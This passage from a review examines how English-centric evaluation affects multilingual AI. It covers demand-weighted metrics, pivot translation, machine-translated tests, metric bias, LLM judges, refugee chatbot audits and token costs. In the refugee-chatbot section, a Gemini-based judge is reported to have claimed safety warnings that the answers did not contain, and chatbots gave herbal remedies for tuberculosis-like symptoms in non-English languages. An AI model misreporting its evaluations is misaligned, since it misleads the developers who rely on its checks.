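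If the best possible performance is unknown, the best observed result takes its place. For translation, Blasi and colleagues divided each BLEU score by 70, the highest published score they found, which was for Serbian and Croatian. A score of 35 therefore gives a utility of 0.5.

Demand is the weight that a language receives. If n is its number of speakers, then

demand = n^τ ÷ the sum of n^τ over all languages

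The exponent τ (the Greek letter tau) sets how much the number of speakers matters. When τ is 1, each speaker counts equally. When τ is 0, each language counts equally, whether it has a thousand speakers or a billion. Values in between are a compromise. The overall score is

M = the sum over all languages of demand × utility

M is 0 if nobody benefits and 1 if every language has perfect technology.

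Blasi and colleagues also suggest estimating demand from wealth. They assign each language a share of its country's gross domestic product (GDP) in proportion to its number of speakers. Nahuatl speakers, for example, make up about 1.3% of Mexico's population, so they assign Nahuatl 1.3% of Mexico's GDP. They then use these amounts as weights in place of numbers of speakers.

Here is an invented example with three languages.

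| Language | Speakers | Share of speakers | GDP | Share of GDP | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 million | 22.5% | $4,500 billion | 90% | 0.9 |
| B | 300 million | 75% | $480 billion | 9.6% | 0.4 |
| C | 10 million | 2.5% | $20 billion | 0.4% | 0.1 |

With speaker-based weights, M is 0.225 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.025 × 0.1, or about 0.51. With wealth-based weights, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.096 × 0.4 + 0.004 × 0.1, or about 0.85. The same technology scores much higher when richer speakers count for more.

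The weights also change which improvement seems most worthwhile. Raising the utility of language B by 0.1 adds 0.075 to the speaker-based score but less than 0.01 to the wealth-based one, while the same increase for language A adds 0.0225 and 0.09 respectively. A team that measured progress by wealth would keep improving language A, although its system is already good. Language C gains little under either set of weights and becomes a priority only if each language counts equally.

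Blasi and colleagues scored real translation systems at 0.25 from English and 0.27 into English when they weighted languages by number of speakers. When they weighted all languages equally, the score was about 0.005, because published results covered only 101 of some 6,500 languages. These figures predate today's language models, which translate far more languages. The method also gives no credit to languages without published results, and it assumes that BLEU scores mean the same thing in different languages. A low score can therefore result from missing tests, an unsuitable metric or a poor system.

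### Wealth predicts research better than speakers do

Blasi and colleagues then asked whether the number of papers on a language depends more on its number of speakers or on their wealth. They estimated the number of papers on each language and fitted nine statistical models that used GDP, number of speakers or neither. The models allowed for the many languages with no papers. The researchers compared how well each model predicted data left out of the fitting.

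The best model used only GDP. The model that used only the number of speakers did clearly worse, by 69.8 points on the scale for comparing predictions, with a margin of error of about 13. Languages with many speakers also tend to have large economies, so the two influences are hard to separate, and the result doesn't prove that wealth causes research. It does fit the explanations above, since wealthy countries have more universities, more digital text and more companies that pay for language technology.

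### Do English pairs simply follow demand?

One defence of testing translation mostly with English is that English is where the demand is, since many people need to read or publish in it. Blasi and colleagues' data allow a partial check. They counted studies of translation between English and 30 other languages, along with the number of speakers of each. The speaker figures appear to leave out people who also know English, which makes sense for measuring who needs translation.

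| Language | Speakers (millions) | Studies into English | Studies out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin Chinese | 908.8 | 16 | 4 |
| Hindi | 299.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Bengali | 232.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Japanese | 128.0 | 7 | 4 |
| Swahili | 89.2 | 1 | 1 |
| French | 47.1 | 12 | 17 |
| German | 30.4 | 25 | 33 |
| Romanian | 16.8 | 13 | 11 |

The number of studies on a language is not proportional to its number of speakers. German has 22% of the entries for the 30 languages but 0.9% of the speakers. Eight South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, have 23% of the speakers but 6% of the entries. Per speaker, German has more than 200 times as many entries as Bengali.

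Wealth explains part of this, particularly why German and French are ahead of Bengali and Swahili. But Japan's economy was larger than Germany's when Blasi and colleagues did their study, and China's was several times larger, yet German had far more studies than Japanese and Chinese combined. Romanian, with few speakers and a modest economy, also had more than either Japanese or Chinese. The likely reason is that the choice of language also depends on which tests already exist. Most of the results came from WMT and IWSLT, another yearly translation competition, and European languages have long been prominent in both.

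Every pair in the table includes English, so these counts can't show whether English itself gets too much attention. To examine that, Blasi and colleagues used trade as a rough measure of the need for translation between two languages. Azerbaijan, for example, bought 16.8% of its imports from Russia, 14.7% from Turkey, 11.2% from China and 8.5% from the United States. By this measure, translation into Azerbaijani should start with Russian and Turkish. None of the 15 pairs with the highest trade-based demand includes English. Some are pairs that researchers have rarely or never studied, such as Russian into Belarusian, Mongolian into Chinese and Albanian into Italian.

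The trade ranking is weak evidence against English, though. It uses shares of a country's trade, regardless of how large that trade is, so it favours small economies that depend on one neighbour. The United States trades with almost everyone, so its trade is spread across many language pairs and English doesn't reach the top of a list of shares. A ranking by the total value of trade would probably include more English pairs. Trade is also an imperfect guide to translation needs. A Turkish company and an Azerbaijani one may not need a translator, because their languages are closely related, while a student in Baku may need English web pages every day.

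A stronger argument for English pairs is that they also allow translation between other languages by pivoting through English. Blasi and colleagues estimated the quality of pivot translation by multiplying the utilities of its steps, so two systems with a utility of 0.8 each give 0.64. English was almost always the best pivot. For Romanian into German, they estimated a BLEU score of 29.4 through English, compared with 18.4 in published results for direct translation. With a small research budget, improving translation between English and Amharic may therefore help more people than building a separate system for Amharic and Thai.

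But this is an argument for building English systems, and researchers would still need to test the combinations, because the multiplied scores are estimates and can't show which information pivoting loses. If researchers test only the English halves, they won't know how well Amharic–Thai translation works. The argument also supports work on English–Amharic and English–Bengali, which had few studies, much more than it supports another paper on English–German.

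Chatbot use isn't conclusive evidence of demand either. English dominates each of the conversation collections, but people who speak several languages may choose English because chatbots answer better in it. Those who speak only a poorly supported language may try a chatbot once and give up, or never try. Developers who use these conversations to decide which languages to test will find little demand for the languages their systems handle worst.

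## Do findings from English pairs hold for other languages?

A system can translate well from Italian into English and from English into Spanish, yet make mistakes from Italian into Spanish that tests of the first two pairs would not show. Researchers rely on English in other ways too. They average scores across languages as if a point meant the same in each, and some check an LLM judge only in English before using it in other languages.

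### What pivot translation loses

Pivot translation relies most directly on English pairs, because it joins two of them to translate between two other languages. In the Italian question *Sei stanca?*, the verb *sei* shows that the speaker is addressing one person informally, and the ending of *stanca* shows that this person is a woman. The correct English translation, "Are you tired?", conveys neither, so a system that then translates the English into Spanish has at least four options.

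| Spanish translation | Person addressed |
|---|---|
| *¿Estás cansada?* | A woman, informally |
| *¿Estás cansado?* | A man, informally |
| *¿Está cansada?* | A woman, formally |
| *¿Está cansado?* | A man, formally |

Only the first matches the Italian. English "you" can also be plural, which adds four more options in the Spanish of Spain. The system has to pick one, and if it defaults to masculine forms, it will address the woman as a man. Each translation step could still pass its own test, since "Are you tired?" is a correct translation of the Italian and all the Spanish versions are correct translations of the English. A direct Italian-to-Spanish system could easily get this right, because both languages mark the same distinctions.

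The information lost by pivoting through English depends on the languages. Finnish and Turkish have no grammatical gender, so pivoting between them loses no gender, but it can lose the distinction both make between an informal and a formal "you", which English lacks. Surrounding sentences sometimes help recover lost information, for example if a name appears nearby.

### When pivoting is still the better choice

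Pivoting through English is still used because few language pairs without English have much parallel text. Blasi and colleagues estimate that it works better than direct translation even between two European languages, from Romanian into German.

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *EnAnchored-X2X*, tested how well training on English pairs carries over to pairs without English. They further trained three language models, each with 7 billion parameters, on about 150,000 sentence pairs that joined English with nine languages: Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They then tested the models on the 72 translation directions among those nine.

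For Meta's Llama 2, the training raised the average score for translation out of English from 83.2 to 85.9 on COMET, a trained metric on which higher is better. In the 72 other directions, the COMET average rose only from 79.7 to 80.1, and the average on a second metric, BLEURT, fell. Translating through English with the same model gave a COMET average of 83.4. The model's gains with English pairs therefore helped other pairs mainly when it translated through English.

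To remedy this, the team used the English pairs to make training data for the missing directions. To get a German–Korean example, they showed the model a German sentence and its English translation and asked for Korean. They sampled four candidates, and a second model scored each against the English sentence. They kept the best and the worst, then trained the translation model to prefer the best. When GPT-4 graded samples of the generated translations out of 100, those made from both the source sentence and its English translation averaged 82.3, compared with 79.6 for pivoting and 78.5 for direct translation.

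The table gives the three models' COMET scores before and after this training, including scores for German into French, which the team tested on WMT's 2022 data.

| Model | Test | Direct, trained on English pairs | Through English | Direct, after the new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 72 directions, FLORES-200 | 80.1 | 83.4 | 84.0 |
| | German into French, WMT | 79.3 | 79.8 | 80.2 |
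| TowerBase | 72 directions, FLORES-200 | 83.8 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| | German into French, WMT | 82.5 | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 directions, FLORES-200 | 84.7 | 84.9 | 85.4 |
| | German into French, WMT | 81.3 | 81.4 | 82.2 |

After the new training, direct translation beat pivoting in every row, but always by less than a point. Pivoting's advantage over direct translation without that training is also smaller on the WMT test than on FLORES, at 0.4 points rather than 3.4 for Llama 2. Yang and colleagues attribute this to FLORES's references, which are all translated from English and so favour systems that also go through English. This is plausible, but the FLORES figure also covers more language pairs. It averages 72 directions, including hard ones such as Korean into Dutch, while the WMT test covers German and French, which are close to each other and have plenty of direct data. A FLORES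 score for German into French would have separated the two explanations.

The new method also keeps some of the weakness of pivoting. The model translates from the Italian *stanca*, so it can choose the feminine *cansada* in Spanish. But the scorer is given only the English "Are you tired?" and has no basis for preferring *cansada* to the masculine *cansado*, so it could pick the wrong one. All nine languages are well supported, and the team expects the method to be harder to apply to low-resource languages, which have little parallel text with English to start from.

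### A test in 198 languages

Multilingual language models raise a similar question. Developers train them on a hundred languages or more but test them on perhaps ten, so they have to rely on those results to judge performance in the rest. In *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024) used machine translation to make tests for far more languages and check whether the results from a few languages hold for the others.

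The study used four existing tests. XNLI, in 15 languages, asks whether one sentence follows from another, and PAWS-X, in seven, asks whether two sentences mean the same. XCOPA asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects, and XStoryCloze asks for the more plausible of two story endings, each in 11 languages. The researchers translated all four tests into 198 languages with the largest version of NLLB they could run, then tested three models. They trained XLM-R on English examples of each task before testing it in the other languages. They gave BLOOMz and Aya-101 instructions in English with no further training.

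For each model, they sorted languages by their share of the training text. They called a language low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of that text and unseen if it made up none. Of the 198 languages tested with Aya, 57 were low-resource and 103 unseen.

The first figure in each table cell is the average accuracy on the low-resource languages that the original test included. The second is the average over all the low-resource languages. Both use the machine-translated questions.

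| Test | XLM-R | BLOOMz | Aya-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (two answers instead of three for BLOOMz and Aya) | 74.4 / 71.9 | 70.9 / 68.3 | 73.5 / 75.5 |
| XCOPA | 66.4 / 61.7 | 63.0 / 54.3 | 82.8 / 79.8 |
| XStoryCloze | 74.1 / 69.9 | 79.4 / 64.5 | 85.5 / 86.4 |

The usual selection made XLM-R and BLOOMz look better on every test. In the paper's introduction, the overestimate is given as up to 7%, but the largest gap in its results is 14.9 points, for BLOOMz on XStoryCloze. On XCOPA, BLOOMz drops from 63.0 to 54.3, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Aya's scores were not consistently overestimated, possibly because its training covered 101 languages, compared with 46 for BLOOMz. For high-resource languages, the original selections were representative, with averages that usually differed by two points or less.

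The first figure in each cell comes from only a handful of languages, so one unusual language can shift it a lot. The samples also leave out every language that NLLB can't translate. Models probably do worst in those languages, so the true gap could be wider.

The study also compared the large models with a small neural network of an older type, which used word embeddings and was trained on English examples of the task. On XNLI this network scored 73% in Bulgarian and 68% in Arabic, compared with 82% and 78% for XLM-R. An above-chance score in a neglected language is therefore weak evidence that a large model has learned much about that language.

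### How far to trust machine-translated tests

Choenni and colleagues defend their method by comparing human and machine translations of the same questions in the languages that had both. Accuracy differed by 2.6 points on average, and the languages ranked in roughly the same order. They conclude that machine translation is an acceptable substitute.

The average difference of 2.6 points is as large as some of the gaps the study was designed to measure, and the differences in some languages are larger. XLM-R scored 49% on the human translation of XCOPA into Quechua and 59% on the machine translation, while in Swahili it scored 66% on the human translation and 58% on the machine translation. Aya did worse on the machine-translated version of XStoryCloze in nine of ten languages, by eight points in Basque, Burmese and Russian.

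A bigger difficulty is that NLLB, like the models under test, is probably weaker in the languages that the original tests left out. When a model fails a question in one of these languages, the cause may be a garbled translation. The team found no substantial link between the models' accuracy and NLLB's translation quality in each language, measured with chrF++. This is somewhat reassuring, but it assumes that chrF++ scores are comparable across languages.

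The method suits only some tasks. Questions with a few fixed answers often remain usable after a clumsy translation, but the team had more trouble translating question-answering tests. Translated questions also keep the cultural content of the originals, so the team suspects that even its lower scores are too high.

### Why the same score can mean different quality

A metric that counts matching words penalizes small errors more in some languages than in others. The English phrase "in our houses" is three words, so a translation that gets one wrong still matches two. Finnish says it in one word, *taloissamme*, so a single wrong ending leaves nothing to match. Trained metrics have a different problem, because the human ratings they learn from exist for only a few languages.

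Measuring the effect is difficult because researchers need translations into several languages that are known to be equally good. *XQ-MEval* (2026) made such translations by damaging good ones, starting with 102 English sentences from FLORES+ and their reference translations in Chinese, French, German, Indonesian, Japanese, Lao, Sinhala, Spanish and Vietnamese. GPT-4o inserted one serious error at a time by adding information, leaving something out, mistranslating a phrase or leaving it in English. Native speakers removed the failed attempts, and the researchers then combined errors to produce versions with one to five of them. The MQM scheme deducts five points for each serious error, so a Lao sentence and a German sentence with three errors each both lose 15.

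They ran nine automatic metrics on these translations. An ideal metric would give the same average score in every language for the same number of errors. The table shows how far seven of the metrics deviated from this, measured as the standard deviation of the nine languages' average scores divided by their mean.

| Metric | 1 error | 3 errors | 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| spBLEU (a version of BLEU) | 1.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
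| chrF++ | 7.6% | 12.0% | 16.2% |
| COMET | 2.5% | 5.1% | 7.6% |
| xCOMET | 10.0% | 20.5% | 28.7% |
| CometKiwi 2022 | 2.4% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| CometKiwi 2023 | 6.1% | 11.2% | 18.9% |
| MetricX-23 | 22.8% | 23.8% | 24.0% |

For most metrics, the spread grows as translations get worse, so scores are least comparable for weak systems, which are common in low-resource languages. The percentages don't show which metric is best, because the metrics use different scales and a small spread matters more when a metric's scores are all close together.

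Chinese translations with three serious errors averaged 55.5 on xCOMET, while Japanese translations with three averaged 49.2. This 6.3-point gap is more than half of the roughly ten points that Chinese translations lost with a fourth serious error.

This affects the common practice of averaging a system's scores over many languages. In *XQ-MEval*, the averages still ranked whole systems well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.90 with the correct order when all nine languages were included. For individual translations, the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.48. The team acknowledges that the system-level figures are inflated because the artificial systems differed widely in quality.

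As a fix, the team adjusted each score for its language:

adjusted score = (score − average for that language) ÷ standard deviation for that language

The adjusted score shows how a translation compares with others in the same language. The adjustment raised COMET's correlation for individual translations from 0.42 to 0.48, but on real ratings of English into German and Spanish, a correlation rose only from 0.45 to 0.47. It also requires damaged translations checked by native speakers, so it isn't available for most languages.

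The main weakness is that the errors are artificial. Each translation otherwise matches the reference exactly, whereas real systems choose different words throughout. Equal error counts may not mean equal quality, since GPT-4o could have removed a minor detail in one language and a main point in another. The team did find a similar pattern in real translations into German and Russian, particularly for xCOMET. All nine directions start from English, so the team did not measure the spread among pairs without English.

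### Who checks the LLM judges?

LLM judges appear to avoid some of these problems because they need no reference and can explain their scores. Much of the confidence in them comes from English, where GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time in the 2023 study that popularized the method. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews the method's use in other languages. Its search of the ACL Anthology as of November 2025 found 650 papers on LLM judges. Only 49 also mentioned multilingual or low-resource settings, and 33 of those used a model to evaluate output.

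According to the review, 23 of the 33 papers compared the judge with human ratings or known correct answers in at least one language. Its paper-by-paper table shows how many did so in every language where they used the judge.

| Languages in which researchers checked the judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| All the languages where they used it | 15 |
| Some of them | 3 |
| English only | 2 |
| Not stated | 3 |
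| None | 10 |

Only 15 papers, fewer than half, checked the judge everywhere they relied on it. Two of the 15 cover only one language each, Romanian and Turkish. Going by their titles, about two-thirds of the 15 are studies of evaluation methods, meant to check judges or metrics, so researchers who only use a judge as a tool probably check it less often than the total suggests.

The review's table has just two papers that validated only in English, so its conclusion that most validation happens only in English is too strong. In one of them, Mendonca and colleagues built a dialogue judge for Chinese, English, French, German and Italian but compared it with human ratings only in English. The ten papers without any validation are the larger problem. For example, Thakur and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare systems in 18 languages, including Telugu and Yoruba, and treated its preferences as correct.

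Results from papers that checked are mixed. Several measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement. In Watts and colleagues' study of ten Indian languages, kappa between GPT-4 and people was 0.49 when they picked the better of two answers, but 0.31 when they scored answers one at a time. Agreement on single answers was particularly low in Bengali and Odia. GPT-4's overall ranking of the systems was still close to the human ranking, so GPT-4 may be good enough to choose a system but not to decide whether a particular answer is acceptable.

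Testing judge models in English can also lead researchers to choose the wrong one for other languages. Cruz Blandón and colleagues found that an OpenAI model matched human labels best in English, while Alibaba's Qwen did best in French, German and Spanish. Raju and colleagues noticed while developing their test that judge models tended to favor English answers even when the user had asked for another language.

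Fu and Liu gave model judges the same material in 25 languages and found an average kappa of about 0.3 between languages, with the lowest consistency in low-resource ones. Larger models and multilingual training didn't reliably improve it. The judges can't have been right in every language, though the study doesn't show which ones they got right.

The review covers only papers in the ACL Anthology, and most of the judges are models from the GPT-4 generation or earlier. Newer models' ratings may be closer to people's. No paper in the review includes an Indigenous language of the Americas or a language of the Pacific islands, so it offers no evidence about how well judges work in those languages. The review recommends having people rate at least a small sample in each language.

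### Is English the right yardstick?

Researchers often treat English as the standard for measuring other languages. Anastasopoulos and Neubig challenged this early on, in a 2019 paper on cross-lingual word embeddings that criticised the default of using English as the hub, the language to which developers align all the others. When they tried other hubs, scores changed noticeably, both for finding word translations and for labelling parts of speech in languages without labelled examples. A low score for a pair such as Czech and Portuguese could therefore come partly from the choice of hub. Today's language models learn many languages together and have no explicit hub, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

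*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) tests the assumption that models understand English better than any other language. The researchers adapted a set of short English comprehension questions into 11 other languages. One item states that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. Answering requires attention to who did what, but almost no knowledge of the world. The researchers put the questions to 40 native speakers of each language and ran each of three models 40 times per language.

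| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Catalan | 94% | 92% | 87% | 77% |
| Russian | 97% | 81% | 91% | 90% |
| Chinese | 97% | 89% | 86% | 73% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

English ranked sixth of the 12 languages for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. For Grok-3, it was among the top five, which were too close to separate statistically. The models were less accurate than people in every language, except for GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian, where the difference was not significant.

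The amount of available text doesn't explain the ranking of the languages. GPT-4o scored ten points higher in Catalan than in English, though far less text is available in Catalan. All three models did worst in Japanese, which is in the top resource class, and DeepSeek-V3 scored about as well as guessing would on yes-or-no questions. Moskvina and colleagues found that all three models were more accurate in languages with vocabulary closer to Spanish, while closeness to English had a weaker effect or, for GPT-4o, the opposite one.

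That explanation should be treated with caution. The analysis has thousands of answers but only 12 languages, and its statistical model doesn't account for other differences between languages, so the very small error margins it reports are misleading. The team also chose Spanish as a reference point after seeing that models did well in it. Some sentences may have become easier for a model in Spanish than they were in English, and the human scores can't rule this out because they are near the maximum in every language.

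The study tests one narrow skill in three models that their developers have since replaced, so English may still lead on other tasks. But Kim and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, also found an exception when they tested models in 26 languages on finding information in long texts. Models generally did better in Polish, Russian and the Romance languages than in English.

The size of a gap also depends on the language used for comparison. In the comprehension test, GPT-4o's accuracy in Greek was 10 points below English but 22 points below Spanish.

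## Who is harmed when evaluation centres on English?

Accuracy gaps between languages matter most to people who can't switch to a better-supported one. Critics argue that English-centric evaluation harms them indirectly, because weak systems can reach them before anyone notices the weakness. Researchers and journalists have found evidence for parts of this argument, but they don't seem to have traced a single case from a missing test to the choice of a system and then to a person harmed by that system.

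### From a missing test to worse service

Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot that answers patients in Pashto, one of Afghanistan's main languages. The table shows how a lack of Pashto tests could harm those patients.

| Step | Evidence | Still an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Developers improve what they can measure | Researchers gain prestige from better scores on standard benchmarks | A new Pashto benchmark would attract similar effort |
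| Buyers choose systems by published scores | For Jinghpaw, FLORES+ scores pointed to the system that translated dialogue worse | Clinics and government agencies rely on such scores |
| Failures in untested languages go unnoticed | In Alaska, a US agency sent out disaster-aid documents that made no sense | Speakers rarely notice and report failures themselves |
| Speakers of those languages get worse service | Chatbots answered refugees' questions worse in Pashto and Kurdish than in English | More testing would have narrowed the gap |

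The last step, from few tests to poor performance, is the weakest, because languages with few tests usually also have little text to train on. A model trained on little Pashto will answer badly in it even if researchers test it thoroughly. The World Bank says that a shortage of online text limits how well AI serves billions of people in poorer countries. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare languages with similar amounts of text but different numbers of tests.

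Testing doesn't guarantee improvement either. WinoMT has tested gender in translation from English into Italian since 2019, but a 2024 study of that pair found that Google Translate still tended to default to masculine forms.

### Poor service and misrepresentation

People can lose time, money or access to something they need when a system serves them worse than it serves others. Respond Crisis Translation provides translators for refugees. In its report *Lost in AI mistranslation*, a Kurdish linguist describes some chatbot answers as "complete nonsense". A Kurdish speaker who gets such an answer is served worse than an English speaker who asked the same question.

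A system can also misrepresent people or their culture. When DeepL and Google Translate turned the gender-neutral Finnish pronoun *hän* into "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse, they added a stereotype that the Finnish sentences did not contain. Such translations give readers a false picture, even if the readers lose nothing they can measure.

A single translation error can cause two kinds of harm. *What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who uses machine translation to put her biography into Italian. The masculine forms in the output misrepresent her, and she has to spend time correcting them, which a man would not have to do.

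### What it costs to correct the gender

Savoldi and colleagues set out to measure that extra work. They first reviewed 105 papers on gender in machine translation and found that only 24 had involved people in assessing bias. Of those, 18 had people judge the system's output, five surveyed people the bias might affect, and one worked directly with a community.

Their own experiment had 88 participants: 74 professional translators and 14 Italian high-school students. Google Translate translated English sentences from MT-GenEval and MuST-SHE into Italian, Spanish or German, and the participants made only essential corrections. For each output sentence, one person made sure it referred to a woman and another made sure it referred to a man. The editing software recorded the time, and the researchers counted the edits per 100 words.

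Each row of the table covers 250 sentences. Times are in hours and minutes.

| Translation from English | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Edits per 100 words, feminine | Edits per 100 words, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated in the English | 2:58 | 2:11 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Italian, speakers talking about themselves | 2:33 | 1:27 | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| Italian, gender left open | 2:38 | 0:57 | 16.5 | 5.5 |
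| Spanish, gender left open | 2:13 | 1:13 | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| German, gender left open | 2:12 | 0:30 | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Italian, gender left open, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 2:27 | 1:08 | 12.7 | 4.0 |

Participants changed 221 of 250 sentences to make them refer to a woman, and 64 to make them refer to a man. On average, the feminine versions took more than twice as long as the masculine ones, or about 19 extra seconds per sentence. They also needed 3.2 times as many edits per word, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as four times.

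Some of the gap comes from sentences that don't state the gender, such as one saying only that Hatoyama worked as an assistant professor. A masculine translation is wrong there only if Hatoyama is a woman. The first row is stronger evidence of a fault in the system, because its English sentences state the gender and the feminine versions still took 36% longer. All the sentences mention people whose gender matters in translation, as biographies and CVs often do, so the extra work would be smaller in most other texts.

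The study also estimated what a customer would pay a translator to correct the Italian. Under one common pricing scheme, the translator earns 35% of the full rate for texts that need fewer than 10 edits per 100 words, and 40% for those that need 10 to 20. The feminine versions averaged 10.9 edits and the masculine ones 4.6, so correcting 5,629 words would cost €202.63 for the feminine versions and €177.30 for the masculine ones, a 14% difference. The prices would have been equal if the feminine versions had needed one edit fewer per 100 words. Under the other common scheme, a flat rate per word, the customer pays the same for both and the translator does the extra work for free.

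Automatic scores weakly reflected this extra work. Savoldi and colleagues compared the feminine–masculine gap in BLEU with the gap in editing effort, sentence by sentence, and found a correlation of only −0.19 with the number of edits and −0.18 with editing time. A developer relying on the BLEU gap would have had a poor idea of which sentences gave women the most extra work.

Like most research on gender bias, the experiment only tested translation out of English, and into three well-supported languages. The harm would probably take a different form in translation into English. If a system translates a Turkish woman's biography with "he", she can correct it in seconds, but only if she knows enough English to notice, and people who use translation systems often don't. Editing time would therefore understate the harm, because errors that nobody corrects add nothing to it.

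### Refugees' questions to chatbots

Respond Crisis Translation and Taraaz, a nonprofit that studies technology and human rights, compared chatbot answers in English with answers in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. In 2025, eight linguists made 655 evaluations of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small. The questions were the kind that refugees and asylum seekers ask about health care, legal procedures, schools and surveillance.

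Every model's answers were less accurate and less useful in the other languages than in English, with the largest differences in Kurdish and Pashto. One question came from a person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who could not see a doctor because of their immigration status. These symptoms can point to tuberculosis. The model gave a list of herbal remedies each time the linguists tested the question in a language other than English. In English, Gemini sometimes refused to give the list and advised the person to seek medical care, but it never refused in Arabic, Kurdish or Pashto.

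A developer who tested this question only in English could have concluded that Gemini had a safeguard that worked at least some of the time. Few developers publish safety results in other languages, so an outsider would have had little reason to doubt that conclusion. But Gemini also didn't refuse in Arabic, one of the most tested languages in Uppadhyay and colleagues' audit, so many benchmarks don't ensure that anyone has tested a particular danger. Chance may account for part of the difference between languages, since Gemini refused only sometimes in English and it is unclear how often the linguists repeated the question.

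Other failures had little to do with grammar. A Farsi answer that would get full marks on a fluency test advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy, which represents the government the refugee had fled.

The project also used a Gemini-based LLM judge, which found problems with tone or empathy in 159 cases, while the linguists found them in 241. The judge never reported uncertainty, and in several cases it reported a safety warning that the answer did not contain. A developer who replaced the linguists with this judge would have thought the models safer than they were.

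Respond Crisis Translation provides human translators and recommends hiring more of them, so it has an interest in the result. The questions were part of a test, and no refugee is known to have followed the advice about herbs or the embassy. Developers have since released newer models, which may answer better.

### Mistranslation in asylum cases

Asylum cases offer more direct evidence of harm, but few details. Respond Crisis Translation reports that authorities often deny applications because of "inconsistencies" that machine translation introduced, and that its staff file expert statements to help reverse deportation orders. It doesn't say how many cases it has handled. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes an Afghan woman who lost her claim after an automated system changed "I" to "we" in her testimony.

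That case dates from before the current generation of language models. Such small errors matter because officials often point to small technicalities in applications, as Ariel Koren, the founder of Respond Crisis Translation, told the news site Rest of World for a 2023 article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. A single wrong pronoun would barely change a BLEU score, so even a benchmark in the right language might not have caught it. In countries such as the United States and Britain, asylum testimony also has to be translated into English, the direction that WMT's general task stopped testing in 2024.

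People continue to use these tools for legal evidence. In *AA v SOSHD*, Lee (2026) describes a British asylum appeal in which a witness had written a letter in Arabic and translated it with ChatGPT. The judge noticed because the letter ended with the chatbot's offer to adapt it into an affidavit, which the appellant's solicitors had missed when they filed it. The witness said his daughter had compared the two versions, and nobody argued that the translation made the evidence less credible. Much can depend on having a relative who reads both languages, although this case doesn't show a mistranslation.

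### Disaster aid in Alaska

The clearest example of a failure that went unnoticed was probably a human one. After Typhoon Merbok in 2022, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid a California company to translate disaster aid information into Alaska Native languages. Fortune (2023) reported that one passage read "Your husband is a polar bear, skinny". Another document was in Inuktitut, a language of northern Canada.

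Gary Holton, a linguist who spent 20 years documenting Alaska Native languages, traced the Yup'ik text to a collection of folklore from the Russian Far East, published in the Soviet Union in the 1940s. He concluded that somebody had copied whole phrases from it, according to KTOO's *FEMA sent ‘unintelligible’ disaster relief information to Alaska Native people* (2023). A person could have done this without translation software.

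The case still supports one step of the argument, that failures stay hidden when nobody who reads the language checks the output. A reporter and translators at KYUK, a local radio station, found the problem. According to KNBA's *Halong highlights questions around use of AI for translating Indigenous languages* (2025), a civil rights investigation followed and FEMA changed some of its policies. FEMA also dismissed the contractor.

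Besides withholding information, the documents gave Julia Jimmie, a Yup'ik translator at KYUK, the impression that someone thought "nobody spoke or understood our language anymore", she told High Country News. When the remains of Typhoon Halong displaced more than 1,500 people in the same region in October 2025, a Minneapolis company advertised for Yup'ik and Iñupiaq translators. Local journalists raised concerns about what part AI would play in the translation, but they didn't document a failure.

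### Paying more for the same sentence

A model can score the same on a benchmark in two languages and still cost users more in one of them. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and companies usually charge by the token. Developers build the list by starting with single characters and repeatedly joining the two adjacent pieces that occur together most often in a large collection of text. Common English words therefore become single tokens, while words from languages with less text in that collection stay in pieces. *The Nordic token tax* (Silfverström, 2026) reports that "meeting" is one token for GPT-6.1, while its Swedish translation *mötet* is two, *mö* and *tet*.

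Silfverström, a co-founder of the AI company Klang, sent the same 3,000 sentences in five languages to twelve recent models. All twelve cost more to use in Swedish, Norwegian, Danish and Finnish than in English. *Inherited Weights* (Camara, 2026) ran 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in 31 languages, through seven tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens) from 2023 and 2024.

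| Language | Tokens compared with English | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 1.32 to 1.68 times | Silfverström |
| Finnish | Up to 2 times | Silfverström |
| Indigenous languages of South America | 1.6 to 2.7 times | Camara |
| Amharic, newest commercial tokenizer tested | 6.8 times | Camara |
| Amharic, older tokenizers | Up to 10 times | Camara |

The widest gap comes from CLEAR, a research consortium on language equity in AI. IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news article based on reporting by Rest of World, says that CLEAR compared 200 languages and found up to a 17-fold difference in token use in one model. CLEAR calls the extra cost a "tokenizer tax".

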